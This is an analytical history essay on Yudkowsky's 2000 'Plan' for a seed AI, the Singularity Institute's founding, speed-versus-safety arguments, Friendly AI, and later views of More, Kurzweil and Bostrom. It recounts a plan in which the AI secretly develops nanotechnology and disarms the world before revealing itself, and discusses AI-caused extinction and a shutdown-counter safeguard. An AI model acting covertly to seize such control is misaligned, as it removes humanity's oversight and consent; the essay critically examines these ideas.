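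The easiest was Flare, a new programming language. Flare would represent programs, their data and their running state in XML, a text format that encloses each item in labelled tags. People and other programs could attach notes to any part of a program without disturbing the rest. Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of notes but no finished design, and he accused himself of "aggravated vaporware". He hoped to release a first version within a year and to have one stable enough for AI work within two. The AI project could start without Flare, but he expected Flare to attract users and give the campaign some credibility.

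The next step was Aicore, a free framework for programs that reason. It would consist of modules, each covering one subject. A module would represent the things in its subject, notice simple facts about them, understand how they served a purpose, and invent new designs. To analyse a company's cash flow, a programmer would write a module about cash flow, and the framework would supply the planning and prediction. Yudkowsky wanted volunteers to develop Aicore openly, as others had developed the Linux operating system, because he thought a mind was "simply too complex" for any one project with a realistic budget.

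Volunteers wouldn't be enough either, so he wanted to start an industry, with programming tools as its first product. People have a part of the brain devoted to vision but none devoted to code, so he compared a programmer to a blind painter working pixel by pixel. An AI with a module for code could find bugs and make software cheaper to write. Since information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, companies would have good reason to buy such tools and improve them.

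After some years, the programs would understand code well enough to translate any language into Flare and Flare into fast machine code. Clemmensen had proposed a similar "self-optimizing compiler". Because the AI would be written in Flare, it could then speed up its own program. Yudkowsky thought the result would be a superbly efficient program that still couldn't do science or discuss philosophy, and he didn't expect runaway self-improvement at this point.

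The seed AI, which he called Elisson, would need a "spark of creativity". Its programmers would explain every part of its design to it, with the reasons for each, and give it the goal of thinking better. If it made real progress and then reached the limits of its computer, they would quietly rent the best supercomputer available for a few days, at a cost of "a couple of million bucks".

Yudkowsky expected the AI to pass quickly from well below human intelligence to well above. The Institute would ideally have a small laboratory in the basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. The AI would use these to develop nanotechnology in perhaps two days. It would announce itself only after microscopic machines had spread across the world and disabled nuclear weapons.

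A few months earlier, in October, Yudkowsky (1999) had imagined a more public ending in *>H: The next 100 months*. Once a month, on Planetary Computing Day, people would donate the world's spare computing power to a charity. In July 2007 the Singularity Institute would book the following January's day, and nobody would mention the Singularity. He dropped the idea from the Plan because such a visible target might attract protests and regulation, and because too many other things could go wrong.

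### Paying for it and controlling it

The Plan needed an organisation to employ people and accept donations. Yudkowsky thought that about $100,000 would be enough to start, provided that $300,000 was available to keep the project going for three years. He had found it surprisingly hard to learn what charities cost to run, and called all his figures guesses.

| Money | What he thought it would pay for |
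|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | A board and charitable status, so that the Institute could apply for grants |
| $100,000 to $1 million | At least two full-time programmers, one on Flare and Yudkowsky on Aicore |
| About $10 million | Development teams, professional writers and offices |
| $100 million to $1 billion or more | Research on the seed AI fast enough that it might beat the deadline |

He chose a non-profit because foundations rarely give grants to anything else. He also expected venture capitalists to insist on keeping the code private, which would leave him with ten paid developers instead of one developer and a thousand volunteers.

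His biggest worry about the Institute was its board. He imagined donors who had thought the Singularity "sounded cool" losing their nerve when the seed AI was almost ready to run, or demanding built-in rules like those of Isaac Asimov's robots. When he asked who should decide how to program the last AI, his first answer was "Well, me, of course." His more general answer was whoever knew most about it. He wrote that the deep policy questions were "ultimately, engineering questions", and that not even a vote of all Singularitarians should settle them. To protect the engineers, he wanted the Institute to publish its accounts and salaries, and to give staff contracts that let them leave with the code and start again elsewhere.

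These arrangements would have made it difficult for any one person, including Yudkowsky, to seize the project, as he intended. They would also have made it difficult for outsiders to stop it. The list's charter had excluded moral questions from members' discussions, and the Plan would have excluded them from the board's as well. That would have left only the engineers to decide whether the machine was a bad idea, and Yudkowsky wanted the leading ones to be committed Singularitarians, partly so that they wouldn't get "cold feet".

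### The weakest links

The best evidence that Aicore could work was Eurisko, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. Eurisko used rules of thumb, including rules for making new rules. It began with advice such as "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". It designed integrated circuits, as well as fleets that won a championship in a space wargame. Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI and thought that matching it would be enough for the first stages of the Plan. He found it "oddly comforting" that Eurisko was the only real attempt at an artificial mind, because it had done pretty well and so there was no long history of failure to explain.

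But a single success is weak evidence, and nobody could examine this one because Lenat never released the code. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a 2009 appeal to programmers, complained that his introductory paper left them mystified about how the program worked, including its main loop. Lenat also helped the program a good deal. Each morning during the wargame project he threw out rules he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked, and he gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the win. EURISKO was a promising assistant, but it relied on this sorting and wasn't close to improving itself without him.

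Yudkowsky later decided that Eurisko had gained very little from access to its own rules because it lacked the insight to use that access. By December 2008, according to a summary of his essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he thought that if a process able to improve other processes was turned on itself, it should either "flatline, or FOOM". "FOOM" was his word for a runaway. He had already worried in the Plan about something like a flatline, in which AIs sharing their discoveries over the Internet might find everything interesting in two days and then stop.

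He had also written that if Eurisko's code were available, "a thousand programmers" would be playing with it. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that people searching Stanford's public archives found the code in late 2023, a few months after Lenat's death. seveno4 has now put a copy online that anybody can run, in *EURISKO*. But this came too late to test the prediction fairly, since most AI researchers had long since turned to neural networks.

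A deeper problem with the Plan was its assumption that building a mind would take a tremendous amount of brilliant design by hand. Yudkowsky rejected the idea that it was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", so he needed a new language, a framework and an industry. The neural networks that eventually succeeded rely on fairly simple training methods, large amounts of data and a great deal of hardware. Programmers did become eager customers for AI, as he predicted, but the tools they bought came from a method he had dismissed.

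His schedule was weakest for the hardest stages. He estimated the early stages from the tasks involved and concluded that Aicore would not have a substantial user base for four years, which made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". For everything after that, including the compiler and the seed AI, he wrote that "it should be possible to do the rest of the work in six". Six years was the time left before 2010. He had no separate estimate of how long it would take to build a mind, so at this point the deadline had become a forecast.

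The Plan also depended heavily on Yudkowsky himself. He could hand Flare to another competent programmer, but he doubted that anyone could build Aicore from his ideas without help from someone unusually talented, which in practice meant him. He tried to avoid fragile assumptions elsewhere. He disapproved of projects that depend on sixteen-hour workdays, and he chose early steps that would be useful even if the later ones failed. These were sensible precautions against ordinary setbacks, but not against a mistake about how minds work.

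Finally, he needed AI to become a large industry without the public objecting to where it was leading. Asked whether such a safe path was possible, he answered "Probably not". He suggested keeping copies of the code in several countries, and being ready to move the project to Australia or China, or to run it anonymously, if governments tried to ban it.

### The Institute

Yudkowsky didn't want to found the Institute himself. He thought he lacked the personality for it, and he advertised in the Plan for someone with energy, charisma and a talent for organisation. He also warned that he would soon have to work on the project "very part-time" unless he found funding. He had designed the list to attract tycoons, but after nine months it had not brought in the funding he needed.

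The help came from Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, who later took the name Atkins. They and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline*.

In its own history, MIRI describes its founders' goal as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky (2001) announced in April, in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, that the Singularity Institute could accept tax-deductible donations. In a longer notice, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he wrote that the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the Singularity. The Singularity Institute started work on Flare that summer.

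By then much of the Plan was out of date. On 1 September 2000, eight months after publishing it, Yudkowsky added a note listing what had changed. He wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the Institute did not intend to develop its AI as open source. A private research team would design the seed AI in three stages, and this approach replaced the Plan's whole sequence of technologies. The instructions for setting up an institute were obsolete because one now existed.

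Only the last of these changes followed from the founding. Yudkowsky attributed the others largely to a better understanding of seed AI, which he had set out in a second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He thought seed AI might take fewer resources than he had supposed, but kept the old strategy in case he was wrong.

Yudkowsky gave more detail in January 2001, after Jim Fehlinger, an Extropian, noticed that Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. He explained that he used to picture the whole human race linking its computers to build the seed AI. Since then, he wrote, "I figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers.

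He had also cut three or four factors of ten from his estimate of the computing power needed to match a person. Brain cells work at only about 200 steps a second, so he thought the brain used enormous numbers of them at once to do what a fast chip could do one step after another. In his 1996 calculation, each factor of ten corresponded to five years. Three or four of them would bring the date forward from 2025 to between 2005 and 2010, the range he had already chosen as his deadline.

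In the Plan he had written that a private effort probably wouldn't be fast enough and that no single project could afford to build a mind. Less than nine months later he was relying on a private team to do it. Nobody had built any part of the AI in the meantime, so the revision was based entirely on a better design on paper. Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, asked where he had written this up and where she could find the development, funding and staffing plans. He had published such plans a year earlier, but for a project he no longer intended to carry out.

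## As fast as possible or as safely as possible?

By January 2001 Yudkowsky believed he could build a superhuman machine within the decade, and he wanted to hurry. Building it was a programming problem, but whether he should hurry depended on what the machine would do, how many people would die before it was built, and what else might kill everyone in the meantime.

### The case for speed

He scattered his argument across several of the *Singularitarian Principles*. Put together, Yudkowsky's reasons were:

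1. About 150,000 people die every day, and a Singularity could save everyone who lives to see it.
2. A war fought with nanotechnological weapons may destroy the world first.
3. People must eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and waiting doesn't change that.
4. Bans push dangerous work into the hands of rogue states and terrorists.
5. A greater intelligence would probably be ethical.

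Nobody disputes that people will die while waiting for the Singularity. All four of Yudkowsky's grandparents were alive, and he did not want them to die. But these deaths are a reason to hurry only if the AI turns out well. If it is going to kill everyone, delaying it by a year gives six billion people another year of life.

Fear of nanotechnology made the matter urgent and was a reason for the target dates of 2005 and 2010. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence, unlike a weapon, could at least have a conscience. No nanotechnological weapons existed by late 2026, so people had far more time than he supposed.

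Yudkowsky showed at most that people will have to face the choice one day. Waiting could still matter, because their chances could be much better on one day than on another. He added that any government strong enough to impose a long delay would do harm of its own by driving the key technologies into secrecy. That is a reason not to force other people to wait, but it doesn't apply to a programmer who decides not to start yet.

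### Solidarity and the "Shiva-Singularity"

The principle of Solidarity, that all humanity has a common interest in a Singularity, rested on Yudkowsky's belief that nobody can put off the choice for ever. He admitted, though, that he couldn't think of any outcome, from complete success to complete failure, that fitted "the empty skies". If intelligent species tend to arise and then become superintelligent, people should see signs of them in space, and they see none. He still concluded that humanity's best chance was to create the Singularity as fast as possible. He should have been less sure, because his account of how civilisations end was missing whatever explains the lack of signs.

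He then considered the worst case, in which people somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate them all, Singularitarians included. He called this a "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction, and thought it might still be a goal that all humanity could share. Dying in the creation of something better seemed to him much less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He found this outcome far less attractive than endless growth for everyone, but he recommended thinking about it, partly because an unpleasant possibility becomes less frightening once people have faced it.

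This argument depends on the words "something better". Killing everyone would make a machine more powerful than people, but not better, since a plague could do the same. The comparison with old age also leaves out children. People who die of old age usually expect others to live on after them, and many care about that more than about how their own lives end. It was also doubtful that all humanity could share the goal, because Damien Sullivan had already made clear in 1996 that he didn't.

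### Nonsuppression

Yudkowsky was sure nanotechnology would lead to a short, planetwide war, yet he opposed banning or regulating it. Under the principle of Nonsuppression, he gave four arguments for leaving other people's dangerous technologies alone.

He compared the futurists' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties acting in their own interest both end up worse off. For every person who loves AI and fears nanotechnology, somebody else probably feels the opposite. If each side sabotages the other, they will leave the field to people with less foresight. He also thought that fear spreads, so anyone who persuaded Congress to pass a Nanotechnology Safety Act would soon see a law against AI and brain enhancement as well.

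He argued on practical grounds that if the democracies stopped, rogue states would carry on, just as refusing to develop nuclear weapons in the 1940s could have handed victory to Hitler or Stalin. But he favoured stopping the spread of dangerous technologies that already existed. Distinguishing development from spread makes sense for nuclear weapons, because the world survived the first ones, but it is much less useful for a technology whose first appearance might be fatal, which is how he thought of nanotechnology.

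The ethical argument was that people can't trust themselves to know which technologies the future needs, and that suppressing some of them is like steering a car by "shooting out the tires". But anyone this unsure of their judgement should also hesitate to remake the world without asking. Yudkowsky had proposed in the Plan that his AI secretly disarm the world, and it is hard to see how he could justify that if he couldn't presume to forbid a nanotechnologist's experiment.

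### The price of a year

His figure for deaths makes it possible to work out how much safety a delay must buy:

150,000 × 365 = about 55 million deaths a year

55 million ÷ 6.1 billion people alive in 2000 = 0.9 percent.

Suppose a good Singularity saves everyone alive at the time and a bad one kills them all. Counting only people already alive, a year's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.9 percentage points.

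This slightly overstates the price, because a Singularity would have saved the people who die during the delay only if it had gone well. If *r* is the risk of extinction from going ahead now, and *d* is the share of people who die in a year, waiting saves more lives when

fall in risk > (1 − *r*) × *d* / (1 − *d*).

The last column below adds an invented 5 percent chance that a war kills everyone during the year of waiting.

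| Risk of extinction if people go ahead now | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay | The same, with a 5 percent chance of a fatal war |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.8 points | 5.6 points |
| 50 percent | 0.5 points | 3.1 points |
| 90 percent | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |

The more dangerous the machine, the less a delay has to achieve to be worthwhile. Somebody who thinks the machine is perfectly safe has nothing to gain by waiting, and Yudkowsky came close to believing this in the 1990s. Although the 150,000 daily deaths were more moving, the war matters about six times as much with these numbers, so his case for haste rested mostly on nanotechnology.

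### Counting people who don't exist yet

The calculation changes if future people count. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe. Every year of delay loses some of those lives, which looks like a far stronger reason to hurry than 55 million deaths. Yet Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should try to maximise the safety of technological development rather than its pace.

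The reason is that galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for one billion years, and each year were worth the same, a year's delay would lose a billionth of the total, while extinction would lose all of it. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years, roughly the figure Bostrom gave.

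Bostrom's argument makes the daily deaths almost irrelevant, but not the risk of war that Yudkowsky feared. A utilitarian should consider the total risk of extinction from every source. If waiting a year really brings a 5 percent chance of a fatal war, then waiting is justified only if it lowers the risk from the machine by more than 5 percentage points.

Many people also reject the starting point, because they think a living person's death is terrible but don't see it as a comparable loss if a possible person never exists. For them, a year's delay is still worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by about 0.9 percentage points. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* analyzes a similar trade-off and concludes that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

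### Friendly AI

These sums matter only to someone who thinks the machine might turn out badly. In 2000 Yudkowsky began working on how to give an AI a morality, and on 15 June 2001 the Singularity Institute published the result, the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean getting any AI that can make real-world plans to act in ways that benefit people and don't harm them. The method had to keep working however intelligent the AI became, so he ruled out any solution that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, and thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain it by force.

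This rejected most earlier proposals, which tried to bind the machine with unbreakable rules. Yudkowsky thought that if an AI stopped wanting to be Friendly, its makers had already lost. He wanted to give it the wishes behind people's instructions. He imagined a world where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both want to prevent accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would share that wish and look up which side is safer. It would also treat its programmers' statements as evidence about what they meant, so that it could correct their mistakes.

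He also proposed some cruder safeguards, including a counter of the improvements an AI had made to itself since its programmers last checked it. At 50,000, or about fifty days' normal progress, the AI would stop improving and call the programmers. At 51,000 it would save itself and shut down, and at 51,050 an emergency mechanism would shut it down if it was still running. He called the basic version a "makeshift safeguard", but wanted every self-improving program to have one.

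After Yudkowsky admitted that an AI could be dangerous, he found new reasons to hurry. He argued that as computers got faster, brute force could replace insight, so less able programmers using cruder methods could build an AI, and eventually somebody might do it by accident. He saw no reason why making an AI Friendly should get any easier. He concluded that the best time for Friendly AI was shortly after AI first became feasible. He also expected Friendliness to take less than a tenth of the programming effort, so a careful project need not fall far behind a careless one.

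This argument is much better than his earlier one because it favours speed for the sake of safety. But it assumes that a theory of Friendliness will be ready by the time somebody can build the machine. If the theory takes longer, the careful team has to wait, and the argument includes no way for that team to hold back anyone else.

Gordon Worley's FAQ has the same weakness. Worley wanted the Singularity "as soon as possible and as safely as possible", and he saw no conflict because he thought the same research would bring it closer and make it safer. That holds only while knowledge of how to make a machine clever and knowledge of how to make it kind grow together. A team that gained the first before the second would bring the Singularity closer and make it more dangerous.

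### Joy's essay

A much better-known technologist, Bill Joy, had meanwhile looked at similar forecasts and wanted to stop. Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. He expected computers to be powerful enough by about 2030 to make thinking robots possible. He feared robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines more than earlier weapons because they could copy themselves, so a single accident or malicious act might get out of control. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge, and cited the treaties against biological weapons as a precedent.

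Max More replied that relinquishment was both unworkable and unethical, because people would go on suffering from diseases that the same technologies might cure. Yudkowsky focused on whether it could work, and answered Joy's repeated claim that "we" must give up these technologies by saying that no such "we" existed. He argued that ending world hunger would be easier than getting humanity to agree not to develop AI. Even if most governments banned the research, he said, computers would still improve, and AI would come within reach of the countries that hadn't agreed, then of small groups, and finally of a lone programmer in a basement. He invited anyone who thought they could halt progress in computing to try getting rid of the world's nuclear weapons first, as a test.

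He also thought that fear distorts how people calculate risk. He imagined someone choosing between a definite 20 percent risk of extinction and a plan with an alleged 5 percent chance of eliminating the risk and a 95 percent chance of raising it to 90 percent. The plan's total risk is more than 85 percent, but the slim hope of perfect safety makes it attractive. He considered relinquishment a plan of this kind. The example is sound, but he supplied the figures that make relinquishment look foolish.

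Yudkowsky was right that Joy's "we" obscured the hardest part of the problem. But a ban can be useful without being permanent or binding everybody. Governments have kept most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, even though they haven't abolished them. By the calculation above, about 9 percent of the people alive in 2000 would die during a ten-year delay, so a treaty that delayed a dangerous machine for that long would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by a larger amount. Yudkowsky's best answer was that a treaty would mainly delay careful researchers, who obey the law.

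He opposed milder regulation for a different reason. He compared a Friendliness law to one requiring programmers to write well-organised code. Programmers who understood the idea would do so without a law, and the rest would write code that only looked organised. No court could check whether an AI shared its makers' wishes. He instead recommended "selective support", which meant choosing the technology one wants to arrive first and supporting its development.

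### The mistake as he later described it

In September 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of essays about how he had changed his mind. They explain well what he came to think was wrong, but they are less reliable about what he had thought at the time, because he found his old writing too painful to reread and wasn't sure of the order of events. Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *Raised in Technophilia* that he first noticed humanity's survival was at stake in about 1997 or 1998, during an argument over whether nanotechnology favoured attack or defence. Yet his outline of November 1996 had already mentioned gray goo destroying the planet. Perhaps he had used the danger to hold readers' attention without really believing in it.

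He recalled responding to the danger by deciding to pursue AI at full speed, as he had already planned. If he remembered correctly, the fear of nanotechnology, which is the largest factor in the calculation above, was not what originally persuaded him to hurry.

The belief that intelligence brings goodness was older, and he had defended it on the Extropian list in 1996. Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed a more ambitious argument from 1997, which was supposed to prove that building a superintelligence was right. If *p* is the chance that life has a meaning, then

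value of an action = *p* × (its value if life has a meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0.

The last term is zero for every action, so it can't affect which action is best. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning. Since they have failed to discover that meaning, they should build a mind that can. Anyone who objects that this mind might wipe out humanity must think either that wiping out humanity is right, or that nothing is right or wrong, in which case building the mind isn't wrong either.

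The argument leaves out the possibility that some things really are right but the machine doesn't care about them. He had assumed, without noticing, that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. He had been good at finding flaws in other people's arguments, and he thought he could have found this one if he had wanted to.

Yudkowsky, in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, described the Friendly AI of 2001 as a contingency plan, in case life turned out to be meaningless. The 2001 book sounds more worried than that. In it he wrote that most kinds of unfriendly AI could make humanity extinct and that the future of humanity was at stake. But what he *did* supports the later account, because he still wanted to start programming as soon as the money arrived. In 2008 he thought that by conceding a little at a time he had been able to patch up his old strategy instead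 of starting again. (The surviving text of the essay has been through at least one later edit, since it calls the institute of 2001 "MIRI", a name it took in 2013.)

Yudkowsky changed his view in late 2002. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he traced the change to an unfinished science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced the future towards a particular outcome without thinking. He saw that natural selection and human intelligence also push the future towards particular outcomes, and began to think of intelligence as a process that squeezes the future into a narrow range of possibilities. Such a process can have any goal, including making paperclips, and making it more powerful doesn't give it a better one.

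He then asked what his 1997 design would have done, and decided that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as "computers without programs to run". Presumably a machine looking for an unknown purpose collects whatever would be useful for any purpose, and never stops if it doesn't find one. This is also the most damaging objection to the Shiva-Singularity, because everyone would have died and nothing better would have replaced them.

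In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky writes that he realized he had to stop and say he wasn't ready to write code. He had often heard, and used to say himself, that a careless project would win if a careful one slowed down. He now suspected that people who said this could easily imagine losing a race but couldn't really imagine killing six billion people by mistake. Winning the race is worthwhile only if the winner's machine is safer than the loser's.

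A reader's comment on the essay preserves a statement Yudkowsky wrote on 9 December 2002, around the time of the break. He wanted research organisations to work on raising human intelligence, and offered them his ideas if somebody would provide at least $100 million a year. He said he had chosen AI because nobody was funding the alternative and computers kept improving.

### The call for a halt

Yudkowsky's views on government changed much more slowly. In 2008 he sympathised more with people who feared technology, but he still thought that the standard arguments against bans were mostly right and that governments would do nothing sensible about Friendly AI. That left him to do the job himself. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he observed that civilisation wasn't handling the problem on its own, and described the mission as "just go do it".

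By 2025 Yudkowsky wanted nobody to build superintelligence, and that year he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) summarises their proposal: nations should enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no end date. In 2001 Yudkowsky had called relinquishment on a smaller scale "implausible to the point of impossibility".

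Yudkowsky's new proposal retains much of his old reasoning. He had predicted that a ban on AI alone would fail because faster computers would keep making AI easier to build, and the new proposal also restricts computers. He had argued that no court could tell a Friendly AI from an imitation, but a court wouldn't need to if both were banned. His warning that AI could fall to less safe builders assumed that some builders were safer than others. MIRI's article *The Problem*, quoted in *A Critique of MIRI's The Problem*, concedes that nobody has a solution for steering a superintelligence, and if every builder would kill everyone, none is safer than another. However, his objection to Joy still applies to his own proposal. The treaty needs a "we" that can hold out against any country tempted to cheat, and the evidence that one exists is not obviously better than it was in 2001.

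Yudkowsky has completely reversed his premise that intelligence brings goodness. By 2016 this reversal was no longer very controversial. Caplan (2016), an economist replying point by point to Yudkowsky's case about unfriendly AI, readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". The older view still has defenders, and the critique of MIRI's article argues that a superintelligence would develop "superwisdom" and would not exterminate people.

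The daily deaths have not gone away either, and in 2026 it was Bostrom who pressed the point. Bostrom puts them at 170,000 a day and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it at once gives them longer lives on average than never building it when

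(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when the risk is below about 97 percent. If people can wait while the machine becomes safer, the best delay in most of his examples is a few years at most, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. For many of his assumptions he recommends moving quickly until the machine is nearly ready and then pausing briefly before using it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström read Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for acceleration, and in *Full Speed Ahead* he called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper doesn't contradict *Astronomical Waste*, because this time Bostrom counts only the people who already exist. On the forum LessWrong, he told a critic that he would not endorse this standard all things considered, but thought it worth finding out what it implies. Because his test uses an average, the gamble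 passes at a risk of 96 percent, even though it would almost certainly kill everyone, including children who could have expected 70 more years.

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept Bostrom's formula and still want their treaty. If the risk is 99 percent, people would live another 14 years on average if the machine is built and 40 if it isn't. In Bostrom's own model, it is best never to build the machine if the risk is extremely high and safety research achieves almost nothing. The two sides disagree more about how likely the machine is to kill people, and how fast that risk can change, than about what a life is worth.

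Yudkowsky and Soares do not want to give up superintelligence for ever either. Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building it after some very long delay, and that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses to guide the world through the transition. Yudkowsky still thinks, as he did in 1997, that the problem is too hard for people as they are and needs greater minds. He now wants those minds to be human, which would start out with human values. In 1993 Vinge listed improving the brain by biological means as one of four routes to the Singularity.

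## The case for gradual change: More, Kurzweil and Hanson

Yudkowsky wanted to build a superhuman machine in 2000 and to outlaw one in 2025, but both times he thought a single project could determine everyone's future. Max More, Ray Kurzweil and Robin Hanson doubted this. They expected changes as large as any in history, but thought these would come from the work of a great many people rather than from one decisive event.

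### More's surge

In February 2002 Kurzweil published a dialogue with More on his website. More complained that people meant different things by "Singularity" and distinguished three meanings. One was a wall, or "prediction horizon", past which nobody can see, and another was a takeover by superintelligent AIs. He preferred the third, which he called a "surge", in which technology would keep accelerating and carry people into a posthuman condition within a historically short time, but the rate of change would never come near infinity and there would be no sudden jump. He was willing to call this a Singularity because it would still be an unprecedented break with the past and people today would understand little of life afterwards.

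In a surge, people change at different times, some perhaps well before others, and one person may become posthuman in stages. More thought it fairly likely that people would stop ageing before anyone became superintelligent. If he was right, someone working on ageing has no reason to wait for AI.

Ten years later he still held this view. 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quoted him as finding the Singularity "a little bit too 'singular'", since the idea seemed to assume that many technologies would converge and take off at the same pace. He expected a surge, or perhaps a series of surges, that might slow down or trail off.

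This is why More favoured spreading effort over many technologies. If medicine, computing and nanotechnology surge separately, each needs its own researchers and investors, and any of them can stall. Yudkowsky thought one machine would supply all the rest, so he saw most other work as a distraction. In the dialogue More also warned about "passive singularitarians", who wait for the Singularity as others wait for the Rapture. He had most likely made the same complaint in 1996. People who expect a surge have less excuse to wait, because no machine will finish the job for them. But they also have less reason to believe what had excited Peter McCluskey, that one person might make the whole difference.

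The weak point in More's view is that an AI that could do research in every field would make all the technologies surge at once. He answered this by doubting that an AI of human ability would quickly become superhuman. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis*, written in response to Hanson's 1998 discussion, quotes More's doubt and refers sceptics to the details of Yudkowsky's own seed AI. Nobody ever built that AI, so the reply depends on an untested design. Still, More's claim was about AIs in general, so a single working design would have refuted it.

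### The proactionary principle

More turned his preference for action into a rule for governments and companies. The rule came out of the Extropy Institute's Vital Progress Summit of February 2004, which Natasha Vita-More chaired. More writes in *The Proactionary Principle* that Kurzweil gave one of the keynote statements there.

The participants attacked the precautionary principle, which regulators use to hold back an activity until they have better evidence that it is safe. *The Proactionary Principle* (2008) lists a strong bias toward keeping things as they are among the precautionary principle's "fatal weaknesses". More also complained that people apply the principle to technology but never to natural viruses, floods or hurricanes.

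Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004) gives an early wording of the principle. It starts from the claim that people's freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". Anyone proposing a restriction should therefore judge the risks by the available science, not popular perception, and account for both the burden of the restriction itself and the benefits people will lose because of it. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More (2005) asked the Extropians in November 2005 to comment on a nearly final text. He offered it as a replacement for the precautionary principle and as the centre of a book he had half written.

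Counting lost benefits is sensible, but More's priorities are a problem when the threat is superintelligence. In a later version of *The Proactionary Principle*, he puts immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible harms before passing ones. Suppose a regulator has time to deal with only one of two dangers. A chemical will certainly kill 1,000 people next year, and a machine has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people in twenty years. The machine's expected toll is 8,000 deaths, so it is the greater danger on average, and extinction is as irreversible as a harm can be. But the chemical is nearer and more certain. More wanted the measure with the highest expected value, which already allows for uncertainty. If the regulator marks the machine down again for being uncertain, the chemical could take priority even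 though its expected toll is only an eighth as large.

More also wanted every decision to include a trigger for reconsidering it once conditions had changed. This is good practice during a surge, when people can learn from their mistakes, but it offers no protection if the first mistake kills everyone. The principle therefore suits superintelligence only if his forecast is right.

### More in 2025

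More returned to the Singularity in his online newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, with "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June 2025 and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in August. A message-board summary, *Okay, here are the answers to your questions*, lists the brakes as economic, organisational, regulatory and psychological. Companies took a long time to reorganise around electric motors and personal computers. Customer-management software works only if salespeople trust one another enough to share their leads. According to the summary, More also doubts, as he did in 1998, that faster thinking alone leads to superintelligence.

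These obstacles would slow the spread of AI through the economy. They apply much less to an AI that is improving other AIs inside one laboratory, because it has no salespeople to persuade.

A reader of the August essay asked whether technological change was accelerating. American productivity rose 110 percent in the 35 years up to 1985, or about 2.1 percent a year, but only 79 percent in the next 35 years, or about 1.7 percent a year. Someone, apparently More, agreed in reply that there was no sign yet of faster growth, but pointed out that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend rather than a smooth curve. Hal Finney had defended Vinge in 1998 with a similar argument about a threshold.

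In a sentence that another reader quoted from the essay, More asks whether people can keep accelerating change while avoiding an intelligence explosion. In 2002 he had presented the surge mainly as the most likely future, but by 2025 he was also treating it as something people might have to work for.

### Kurzweil's curves

Kurzweil also expected people to change along with their machines, but he was much surer of the schedule. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, quotes his claim that the twenty-first century will bring not 100 years of progress but "more like 20,000". He measured progress in years at the rate of 2000 and assumed that the rate doubles every decade. Crediting each decade with the rate it reaches by its end gives

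10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

Half of that total falls in the 2090s. If the rate rises smoothly instead of in steps, the century contains about 14,800 years of progress, or about 5,600 if the rate doubles every twelve years instead of every ten. A more basic problem is that progress as a whole has no unit, so nobody can check whether its rate doubles.

Kurzweil based his dates on the measurable growth in how much computing a thousand dollars buys. He expected AI to match people by 2029 and put the Singularity in 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He chose 2045 as a very high point on that growth curve, but the next doubling should take about as long as the last. Nobody could start this Singularity the way a programmer could start a seed AI.

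The Human+ AI Project, which Vita-More organises, credits Kurzweil with thirty-five years of accurate predictions. Kurzweil counted 86 percent of his own predictions for 2009 as correct, but an independent assessment would be stronger evidence.

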